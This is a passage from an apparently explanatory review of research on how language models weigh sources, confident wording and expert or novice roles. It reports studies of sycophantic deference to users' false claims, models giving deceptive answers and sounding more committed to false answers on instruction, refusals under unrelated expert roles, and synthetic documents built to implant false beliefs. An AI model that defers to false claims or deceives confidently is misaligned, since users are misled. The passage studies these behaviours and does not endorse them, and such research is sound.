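Still, trusting accurate sources may help a text predictor, because their content helps it predict other documents. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Wikipedia article, which is probably more useful for predicting other text than a post on the message board 4chan. If a model learned which sources are useful for prediction, it might absorb more from them.

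To test this, they used Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each on matters such as occupation and nationality. They replaced the people's names with random aliases, so that a training document might ask what "xyz" did and answer "Queen". Other documents, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word is a tag that stands for the source. The tags were random strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from the experiment, which had two stages:

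1. The model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag always named the right person, and definitions with the unreliable tag always named the wrong one. For example, a definition might identify an alias as Socrates while the answers placed that person in Britain.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for new people, without any questions. Some definitions carried the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but all of them now named the right person.

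Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, it answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag, though they describe the differences as "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, and the second stage did not reward it for treating them differently. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how much the model learned from each source in the second.

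Dawid and Skene infer reliability from agreement among annotators. Here, by contrast, the model can check each source against the questions and answers in the first stage. On the web, it could check a source only against other text, so a source would seem reliable if it agreed with the rest of the corpus. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable.

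They also varied how well the tags predicted reliability. The model ignored uninformative tags, and the gap grew as the tags became more accurate. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions.

Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect that a definition is wrong only if it has already learned something about the person. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and weakly in a small model they trained from scratch on a task about numbers.

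### Possible mechanisms and an unexplained result

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both contribute. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training documents push the model's parameters. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions were more similar to those of the matching questions and answers when the definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag should therefore also improve the model's answers about that alias. In theory, training on larger batches of documents should weaken the pressure toward similar gradients, and it did weaken the effect. But it also made the model worse at everything else, so this test is not decisive.

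The other possibility is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and learns to look up only the reliable ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activity during a question to detect which tag had accompanied the alias's definition. The probes failed in the standard version of the experiment, so the model probably does not check the source when it answers. Any difference in trust would then have to lie in how it stored the information.

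Some definitions in the second stage carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. A source with no track record should get a weight between those of a reliable and an unreliable one, so this result remains unexplained. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one. The gap between the two familiar tags may therefore come more from distrust of the unreliable source than from trust in the reliable one.

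The experiment used artificial data with explicit tags. A test with more natural documents found that the source mattered much less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents designed to implant false facts. Changing the people and institutions that made the claims had little effect on the implanted beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the beliefs somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

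### Training with web addresses attached

A web page's address identifies its source, but developers usually leave it out of the training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added the site's name to the top of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The model had to predict only the text that followed the name.

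A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained with the addresses on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks, compared with 55.7% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three different corpora. On TruthfulQA, the addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. The standard model reached 37.8% with more data, so most of that gain did not depend on the addresses.

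The addresses also gave users a way to steer the model. This table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model saw a question with no examples:

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

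According to the author-mixture account, the address gives more weight to authors who write for that kind of site, as the physics textbook did in section 1. Invented addresses also raised scores. When Gao and colleagues wrote a suitable one for each task, the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, whereas the standard model gained only 0.1 points.

An ablation suggests a simpler explanation for these results than that the model learned which sites to trust. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, so the model could tell that two documents came from the same site but not which site. The average score was again 56.7%, and labels describing a document's topic worked almost as well (56.6%). Gao and colleagues conclude that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents. They suggest that the model may either give priority to the useful groups or simply organize what it learns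 better, without any knowledge of quality.

The ablation with random strings doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Krasheninnikov's tags were also random strings and still came to signal reliability. It shows only that the address doesn't need to be meaningful to the model in advance. One could test whether the model learns which sources are reliable by training it on two groups of documents that contradict each other about new facts, then checking which group's claims it reproduces.

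Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared labeling training pages with their web addresses and labeling them with scores from 0 to 5 for educational value. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The quality scores brought no such gain, which is surprising if models train faster because they learn to favor good sources. But the corpus already consisted of high-quality pages, so the scores may have varied too little to help. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from Gao's two-phase schedule, though their data and evaluation were different. They mixed labeled and unlabeled text throughout training instead.

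### When labels weaken inference about the source

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the addresses raised accuracy from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt contained five worked examples, but made almost no difference without examples (46.7% to 46.9%). Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in an artificial language, and they offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025).

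They generated sequences of symbols from 32 related grammars. Each grammar resulted from five choices between two sets of rules. During training, half of the sequences came with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. The models then had to complete unlabeled sequences. The table shows the percentage of completions that were grammatical:

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
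|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Models trained with detailed labels did very badly on short prompts. On longer prompts, models trained with one or three labels did slightly better than the model trained without any. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture equation of section 1, replacing the author with the label. A model trained with labels gets practice at continuing text from a known source, but less practice at inferring the source from the prompt. Probes of the models' internal activity support this account. After a short prompt, the probes identified the grammar no better than chance in models trained with three or five labels, but did better in the model trained without labels.

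The collapse is clear, but one finding is hard to reconcile with this explanation of it. Without labels, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well at every position, including early ones. A model that could not infer the grammar from five symbols should have made worse predictions there. Higuchi and colleagues also found no difference in calibration.

If the result carries over to natural language, labeling sources during training has a drawback that matters especially for the author-mixture account. A model could get better at writing like a known source but worse at recognizing one from a short question.

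### Named sources that disagree

Other experiments test which sources already trained models favor when the sources conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. All the models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

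This ranking is plausible as a first guess, but repetition easily overturned it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government agency is as reliable as annotator A in section 2 (90%) and social media users are as reliable as B and C (60%), with independent errors. The table compares the correct probabilities with the average change that Schuster and colleagues observed in the models' preference between the agency and social media:

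| Evidence against the agency | Correct probability that the agency is right | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|---|
| One user, once | 0.86 | (starting point) |
| The same user's table twice | 0.86 | 30 points |
| Two users, in separate tables | 0.80 | 34 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 0.80 | 6 points |

Repeating a table made the models prefer the user's answer to the agency's, even though repetition adds no evidence. Two separate users do add evidence, but the models responded strongly only when the table appeared twice. The invented reliabilities affect how large the correct changes are, but not the conclusion that neither repetition nor the layout of two users' reports should matter.

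Prompting the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between government and unattributed information. All 13 models had gone through post-training, so the experiment does not show how much of the ranking comes from pretraining.

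### Stated and actual reliability

A model given only a source's name has to guess how reliable the source is, so some experiments state the reliability. If a source that answers four-option questions is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its answer should multiply the odds of the chosen option against any other by 3r/(1 − r). This factor is 27 at 90% reliability and 1 at 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. At 0%, the factor is 0, so the model should rule the option out.

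*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared a Gemma and a Qwen model with this kind of benchmark. Both models moved substantially toward the source's answer when the source's stated reliability was 25%, and even when it was 0%. The shift was larger at 1% than at 5%. The models seem to have treated the mere mention of an answer as a reason to choose it.

Models also differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the source always suggested a wrong answer. A Gemma model followed it 1.3% of the time when its stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Following a source said to be 90% reliable can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong, depending on how sure the model is of its own answer, so these rates aren't enough to tell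 which model weighed the evidence best.

A model judging real news outlets has to rely on what it has learned about them. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.03) between an outlet's independently scored reliability and how much models changed their answers in response to that outlet. The correlation with popularity was slightly higher, at 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at identifying reliable outlets.

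Part of that study distinguishes between misjudging sources and failing to act on judgments about them. When models were prompted to rate each outlet before answering, the changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.09 with the outlets' actual reliability. The models acted on their ratings to some extent, but the ratings were poor.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that models defer more to answers attributed to human experts than to answers attributed to other language models. The experiment assigned these labels regardless of which answers were right, so it measures how much the label influences models, not whether they have learned which sources are reliable. A source's past performance might be a better guide to its reliability. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in peers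 based on earlier interactions.

### Statistics that cannot be true

How a source presents a claim can influence a model more than whether the claim makes sense. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a single estimate. In one version, an analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed with a company, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The correct interval for a sample of that size is more than 50 times as wide.

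When asked to review this claim on its own, every model spotted the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in 12% to 29% of cases, and even then they often endorsed the analyst. Across three subject areas, a lone dissenter gained about 74% as much influence when impossible statistics were added to a description of the method as when valid ones were. A description that read like competent analysis had a large effect, while technical jargon from an unrelated field had very little.

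Pradhan and Goley measured a dissenting source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the other sources, to 1, where it matched the dissenter. A checklist that named the exact flaws to look for lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, and the influence of valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which seems too strong because the influence of impossible statistics fell about twice as much. For two open models, however, the checklist increased the influence of both kinds of statistics.

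They attribute the failure to the training text. Published statistics are almost always consistent, so learning to check them would do little to improve a model's predictions. The language of careful analysis usually accompanies good work, so giving weight to that style is a reasonable way to recognize reliable authors in such a corpus, but anyone can copy it.

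## What assertive wording does to accuracy

A confident tone is as easy to copy as the language of careful analysis. What it indicates depends on how it enters the prompt. If a prompt ends with "I'm certain it's", the model has to finish a confident author's sentence, so the phrase is evidence about whoever supplies the answer. If a user writes "I'm certain that water boils at 100 °C on Everest, right?", the confident person is the one asking. The question hints at the kind of conversation this is and proposes an answer, which may itself be evidence. An instruction such as "Answer confidently" shows what tone the user wants but gives no direct evidence about what the person answering knows.

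### Assertive authors in the invented population

The example in Section 4 has 200 informed authors, who are right 90% of the time, and 800 uninformed ones, who are right 50% of the time. Suppose 30% of the informed authors and 60% of the uninformed ones write assertively, perhaps because people who know a subject also know its exceptions. An assertive passage could come from 60 informed authors or 480 uninformed ones, which lowers expected accuracy from 58% across all authors to 54%. A hedged passage could come from 140 informed authors or 320 uninformed ones, which raises it to 62%.

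An assertive tone also weakens a cue of expertise. In section 4, half of the informed authors and a tenth of the uninformed ones used technical terms, which gave an accuracy of 72%. If tone and vocabulary are independent among authors of each kind, asking for an "assertive expert" leaves 30 informed authors and 48 uninformed ones, and accuracy is only 65%. The last column of the table swaps the two rates, so that 60% of the informed and 30% of the uninformed write assertively:

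| Author the prompt suggests | Weight of informed authors | Expected accuracy | Accuracy with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 20% | 58% | 58% |
| Assertive | 11% | 54% | 63% |
| Hedging | 30% | 62% | 55% |
| Expert | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| Assertive expert | 38% | 65% | 79% |
| Hedging expert | 69% | 77% | 67% |

The author-mixture account doesn't predict whether assertive text is more or less accurate than hedged text. An encyclopedia may state known facts flatly and hedge disputed claims, while the most confident people on a forum may know the least.

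The result for the assertive expert also depends on assuming independence. Suppose that 30% of informed authors and 60% of uninformed authors still write assertively overall, but that among authors who use technical terms, the rates are 45% and 30%. The assertive expert is then right 76% of the time, more often than an expert of unspecified tone, even though assertiveness alone still lowers accuracy to 54%.

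These figures are calculated as if the prompt described the author. An instruction to sound assertive could work differently, because any author can follow it. If all 1,000 authors would sound assertive when asked to, their tone would be unrelated to their knowledge, and accuracy would stay at 58%.

### Fifty phrases before the answer

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, tested how assertive wording affects a model's accuracy. They asked trivia questions, started the answer with a phrase such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", and let the model finish the sentence. Their 50 phrases, called epistemic markers, included hedges, expressions of certainty and references to a source. The main model was the original GPT-3, a base model. The questions all had one-word answers and came from TriviaQA, Google searches, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and a list of 53 capital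 cities.

Averaged over the four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of uncertainty and 40% after expressions of certainty. On TriviaQA, "I'm certain it's" gave an accuracy of 42%, compared with 56% for "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Zhou and colleagues had expected certainty to help, if it had any effect. They then tested five more models, including smaller versions of GPT-3 and two models that had gone through post-training, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

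| Model | After boosters ("I'm certain it's") | After hedges ("maybe it's") | Without a reference to evidence | With a reference to evidence ("Wikipedia says it's") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Babbage | 25.7 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| Curie | 31.3 | 33.3 | 30.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | 39.2 | 46.8 | 43.3 | 44.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 | 82.0 |

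Hedges led to more accurate answers than boosters in every model except the smallest. References to evidence improved accuracy in all six models, although in GPT-3 they helped on only three of the four sets of questions. The six phrases with the highest accuracy across all models and questions named Wikipedia or the internet, even though nobody had looked anything up. This fits the author-mixture account, since people who write "Wikipedia says it's" have often just checked. The source seemed to matter more than the tone, since the assertive "Wikipedia confirms it's" was also among those six phrases.

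Much of the drop in accuracy after expressions of certainty came from verbs that presuppose a statement is true, such as "know" and "realize". After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital only 14% of the time, compared with 100% after many other phrases. But "We realize it's" is an odd way to begin a quiz answer, and might more naturally lead to "difficult" than to "Paris". Some of the drop may therefore come from the awkward wording rather than from GPT-3 imitating an ignorant author. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how predictable a phrase was to GPT-3 and its accuracy after that phrase, which rules out one simple version of this explanation.

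The comparison with plain questions fits the invented population less well. Hedged phrases should do better than no phrase, but on TriviaQA the plain question gave 62.5% accuracy, more than every phrase except "Online says it's" (66%). On the *Jeopardy!* questions, adding only the neutral "It's" lowered accuracy from 45% to 38%, and the best of the 50 phrases was the assertive "It must be", with 39%. Starting the answer for the model apparently lowers accuracy by itself, whatever the tone.

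GPT-3 also spread probability more evenly among the alternatives to its most likely answer after a hedge than after an expression of certainty. When it answered correctly, it gave the right answer slightly less probability after a hedge on three of the four sets of questions (53% against 55% on TriviaQA). Zhou and colleagues conclude that hedges don't improve accuracy by raising the model's confidence in its answer. The lower probability on right answers is weak evidence for this, however, because the model answered more questions correctly after hedges, and the additional ones were probably harder.

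### Certainty in questions, doubt in answers

To explain the result, Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using the copy in the Pile, a public training corpus. Per million words, expressions of certainty appeared 280 times in questions and 104 times in answers, while expressions of uncertainty appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people giving it wrote things like "I think this should work for you". A model that has learned this pattern might treat "I'm sure" as a sign that the writer needs an answer, and continue the text as that person would.

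The evidence that uncertainty is expressed more often in answers is stronger than the evidence that certainty is expressed more often in questions. "I know" accounts for 245 of the 280 expressions of certainty in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, the rates are almost equal, at about 34 and 35. "I'm sure" and "I'm certain" are still somewhat more common in questions, but "it must be" is more common in answers. Without "I think", the most frequent hedge, there are still more than twice as many expressions of uncertainty in answers as in questions.

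Numbers gave a similar result. With phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's", accuracy usually peaked when the stated figure was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. Zhou and colleagues read 100 examples of "100%" in the Stack Exchange posts. In 44 of them the writer negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. The drop makes sense if the model associates "100%" with doubt even when the prompt contains no "not".

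These counts support the idea that models imitate the people who use such phrases, but they don't prove it, because they record where the phrases occur and not whether the answers that follow are wrong. Stack Exchange posts also differ from trivia answers, and OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 on the Pile, which came out later. A direct test would train one model on a corpus in which assertive authors are usually right and another on a version of that corpus in which they are usually wrong, then give both models the same assertive phrase.

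*It's All Training* (2026) comes closest to the first version. It describes models trained on synthetic text in which explicit markers label individual claims as confident or uncertain. In three of the four models, outputs with mostly uncertain markers were less accurate. In one with 350 million parameters, 35% of facts were correct when confident markers dominated and 25% when uncertain ones did. Confidence went with accuracy in these models, unlike in GPT-3's trivia answers. But the models chose the markers themselves, so a difficult topic could explain both the markers and the errors.

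Zhou and colleagues used examples to teach GPT-3 to hedge answers to which it gave a low probability. It was then right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% of the time when it didn't. A hedge that a model chooses can be a sign that a question is difficult, even if the same hedge in a prompt makes a correct answer more likely.

### Markers inside factual statements

In a newer experiment, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) found that hedges reduced accuracy more than assertive words did. They put the markers inside statements such as "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan". For each of 7,731 facts, they gave each model several versions of a statement, one with the right answer and the others with wrong ones. They counted the version with the highest probability as the model's answer.

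Adding "certainly" lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, and adding "possibly" lowered it by 2.7. "Possibly" lowered accuracy more than "certainly" in 29 of the 35 models and variants tested. Longer phrases lowered it further, by 3.6 points for "I'm 100% confident that" and 5.6 for "I'm 0% confident that". Taken literally, the second phrase means that the statement is almost certainly false, so a model that processed it correctly should have chosen the wrong answer nearly every time. The small drop suggests that the number had little effect on the models' answers.

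Genre could explain the difference from the trivia experiment. A person who begins a forum reply with "maybe it's" may well know the answer, but someone who writes that a man "possibly died in Afghanistan" is probably describing a death with conflicting records. Assertive statements would then be more reliable in encyclopedic text, as in the last column of the table of invented authors. Kissling and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Nearly every added phrase lowered accuracy, so unfamiliar wording may also explain part of the result.

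In the same experiment, "possibly" reduced the models' overconfidence more consistently than the numerical hedges did. A hedge can therefore make a model slightly less accurate but better calibrated.

### Instructions to be persuasive or brief

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions about tone by asking models for factually correct answers, delivered either plainly or in the most persuasive manner possible. It used three open models and two benchmarks meant to elicit misleading answers: DeceptionBench, which has 300 scenarios with conflicting motives, and MASK, the honesty test from section 1. Another language model judged whether each response was deceptive.

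Asking for persuasion changed the share of deceptive responses by at most four percentage points in the six comparisons, and none of the changes was statistically significant. It had more effect on how the models rated their answers. Each model scored its answer from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be true and on commitment, Asad and colleagues' term for how firmly the model could defend it. Among responses that were deceptive under both instructions, commitment rose in four of the six comparisons, by as much as 0.17, stayed the same in one, and fell slightly in the other.

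Commitment and reported belief diverged most clearly when Asad and colleagues asked for false answers. On a set of ethical dilemmas, telling a Qwen model to make false answers sound as certain as possible, rather than merely honest, raised its average commitment from 0.44 to 0.85. Its reported belief that the answers were true stayed close to zero (0.07 and 0.05).

These results fit the idea that an instruction any author can follow changes the tone without selecting a less knowledgeable author. They are only indirect evidence about accuracy because an honest mistake doesn't count as deception. The persuasive instruction also asked for a correct answer, which could have canceled out any harm from the tone.

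Asking for brief answers had a clearer effect on accuracy. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with questions based on satirical news, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model failed if it presented the joke as fact. Instructions to answer briefly significantly reduced the accuracy of 11 models, by up to 20%.

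Brief answers usually sound assertive because they leave little room to express doubt. On the author-mixture account, they could be less accurate because people who give short, unqualified answers are less careful. Le Jeune and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that correcting a false assumption takes more words than accepting it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but asking for brief answers to questions without false assumptions could, because only the first explanation predicts a loss of accuracy there.

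In *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)*, Combessie (2025) announced a second version of the benchmark that added reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Combessie concluded that newer models are not always more factually accurate or more resistant to misinformation.

### Users who sound sure

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how confidently users presented false claims about subjects such as alternative medicine and conspiracy theories. A model passed if it rejected the claim or expressed doubt. Ten of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 15%, when the user sounded confident. Four of these ten were not significantly affected by brevity. Of the 11 models that were, five, including all three Claude models tested, were not significantly affected by the user's tone. The two effects may therefore have different causes.

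The confident prompts differed from the others in content as well as tone. Unsure users asked "Could it be true that...", while some very confident ones said that a brilliant teacher had explained the claim, or that all scientists now agreed with it. Taken at face value, such statements are additional evidence for the claim. Some of the confident prompts also didn't ask a question, so a model could continue the conversation without judging whether the claim was true.

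Because the claims were always false, these results cannot distinguish deference to the user from author inference. If the model takes a confident user as a cue to careless authors, accuracy should fall whether the user is right or wrong. If the model defers to the user, its answers should move toward whatever the user says, so accuracy should rise when the user is right.

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models on 2,000 true statements. For each one, the user claimed to know it was correct, claimed to know it was incorrect, or admitted to not knowing. Most models became more accurate when the user was right and less accurate when the user was wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by more than 35% in the first case and fell by nearly 30% in the second. Deference explains this pattern much better than author inference. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which became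 more accurate in both cases, which neither explanation predicts.

Deference cannot explain the results for trivia questions, because "I'm certain it's" doesn't propose an answer for the model to defer to. The model's inferences about the author and the effects of awkward wording remain better explanations.

Some deference is reasonable. If a user is right 80% of the time, their disagreement should divide the odds that the model's answer is right by four. A model that was 71% sure should then switch, because its confidence falls to 38%, while one that was 89% sure should keep its answer at 67%. o3-mini's stated confidence averaged 71% on facts where its verdict changed with the user's claim and 89% on facts where its verdict stayed the same. Most of the other models were also more consistent on facts they had been surer about, although GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. The example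 shows that being more consistent when surer is compatible with weighing evidence, but it doesn't show that 80% was the right amount of trust.

The models didn't adjust their stated confidence enough to reflect these changes. Every model's calibration error was lowest when the user was right and highest when the user was wrong. For o3-mini, the difference was about 68 percentage points.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested how the certainty of a user's wording affects models' answers. Six models made judgments with no agreed answer, such as who was at fault in a personal conflict, in prompts that included the user's opinion with low, medium or high certainty. Bhalla and Gligorić paired each prompt with one giving the opposite opinion to measure how far the answers moved toward the user. The answers generally moved further when the user sounded more certain, especially when the opinion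 was phrased as a command. Opinions phrased as questions usually had less effect. But on debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from highly confident users.

A person's confidence can be evidence, as with the annotator in section 2 who was right more often when sure. Bhalla and Gligorić therefore go too far in treating a response to certainty without new facts as an effect of social pressure. The question is how much weight confidence deserves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work that compared models with Bayesian inference and found that the models moved too far toward users' beliefs.

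A desire for approval doesn't seem to be the main reason for such deference in recent models, though it is often given as the reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy increased. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

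Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user's false belief. An unsupported claim still had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Training on human approval could have created this tendency to follow the user, even if it no longer depends on who will see the answer.

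Reducing deference can also make a model less likely to accept corrections. In one comparison, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had initially got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of suggestions from the user and 98% of those from a credible source, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported deference to users also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

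## What expert and novice roles do to accuracy

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Playing Pretend* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested giving a chatbot a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". A role prompt names the kind of person who should answer, so it is a more direct cue to the author than an instruction to be persuasive (section 6). However, a model could still comply by copying only an expert's manner.

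If a role works as a cue, its effect should depend on whom the model would otherwise imitate. In the invented population of section 4, informed authors are right 90% of the time and uninformed ones 50%. One cue of expertise multiplies the odds of an informed author by five, and one cue of ignorance divides them by five. The table shows the expected accuracy of two models, one that imitates authors in general and one that already imitates mostly informed authors, as post-training might teach it to do:

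| Weight of informed authors before the role | No role | Expert role | Novice role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 72% | 52% |
| 97% | 89% | 90% | 85% |

The expert role raises the first model's accuracy by 14 points and the second's by only one. A more convincing novice role could lower either model's accuracy to 50%, the level of the uninformed authors.

The account is therefore consistent with an expert role raising accuracy or leaving it unchanged. It is harder to reconcile with an expert role lowering accuracy, or with a convincing novice role not lowering it.

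### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

Basil and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models. They used two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the subject answer 65% of them correctly, and skilled outsiders with web access answer 34% correctly. The other set was 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options. Models often answer a hard question differently across attempts, so the researchers asked each question 25 times with each prompt.

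The roles included world-class experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly raised the accuracy of any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles brought no significant gain in five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. Five expert roles modestly helped the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert added 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

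When given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A historian might decline a chemistry question, so these refusals suggest that the role affected whom the model was imitating, but they don't show that the model had lost access to any of its knowledge of chemistry.

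The roles with little knowledge did more harm. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the toddler and layperson roles lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy. Across the experiment, the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication. However, the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, which Basil and colleagues consider a quirk of that model. The increase may also be due to chance, since there were dozens of comparisons.

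The overall pattern resembles the second row of the table. Expert roles raised accuracy little or not at all, and novice roles lowered it somewhat. The models still got many questions wrong, but that doesn't count against this reading, because under this account accuracy is limited by what the best-informed authors know.

However, the novice results are weaker support than they seem. Two of the three descriptions mention confusion or false beliefs, so a model could score lower by following the instruction to be mistaken. Accuracy also fell far less than it would for a real toddler, who could only guess and would get about 10% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. On GPQA Diamond, Basil and colleagues report significant losses in only two models.

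### Names, favorite colors and education

If roles affect accuracy by pointing to better- or worse-informed authors, details unrelated to knowledge should make no difference. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested this by telling models, for example, that their name was Yumi or Gustavo, or that their favorite color was green. They tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in math, reasoning and factual knowledge.

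Details such as a name or favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The loss was significant on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. These figures exaggerate the effect of a typical name or color, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues recorded the worst result among twelve names or six colors for each task. But names and colors also lowered accuracy on average in a regression across all tasks and models. The author-mixture account doesn't obviously explain this, since someone whose favorite color is green should know as much math as anyone else.

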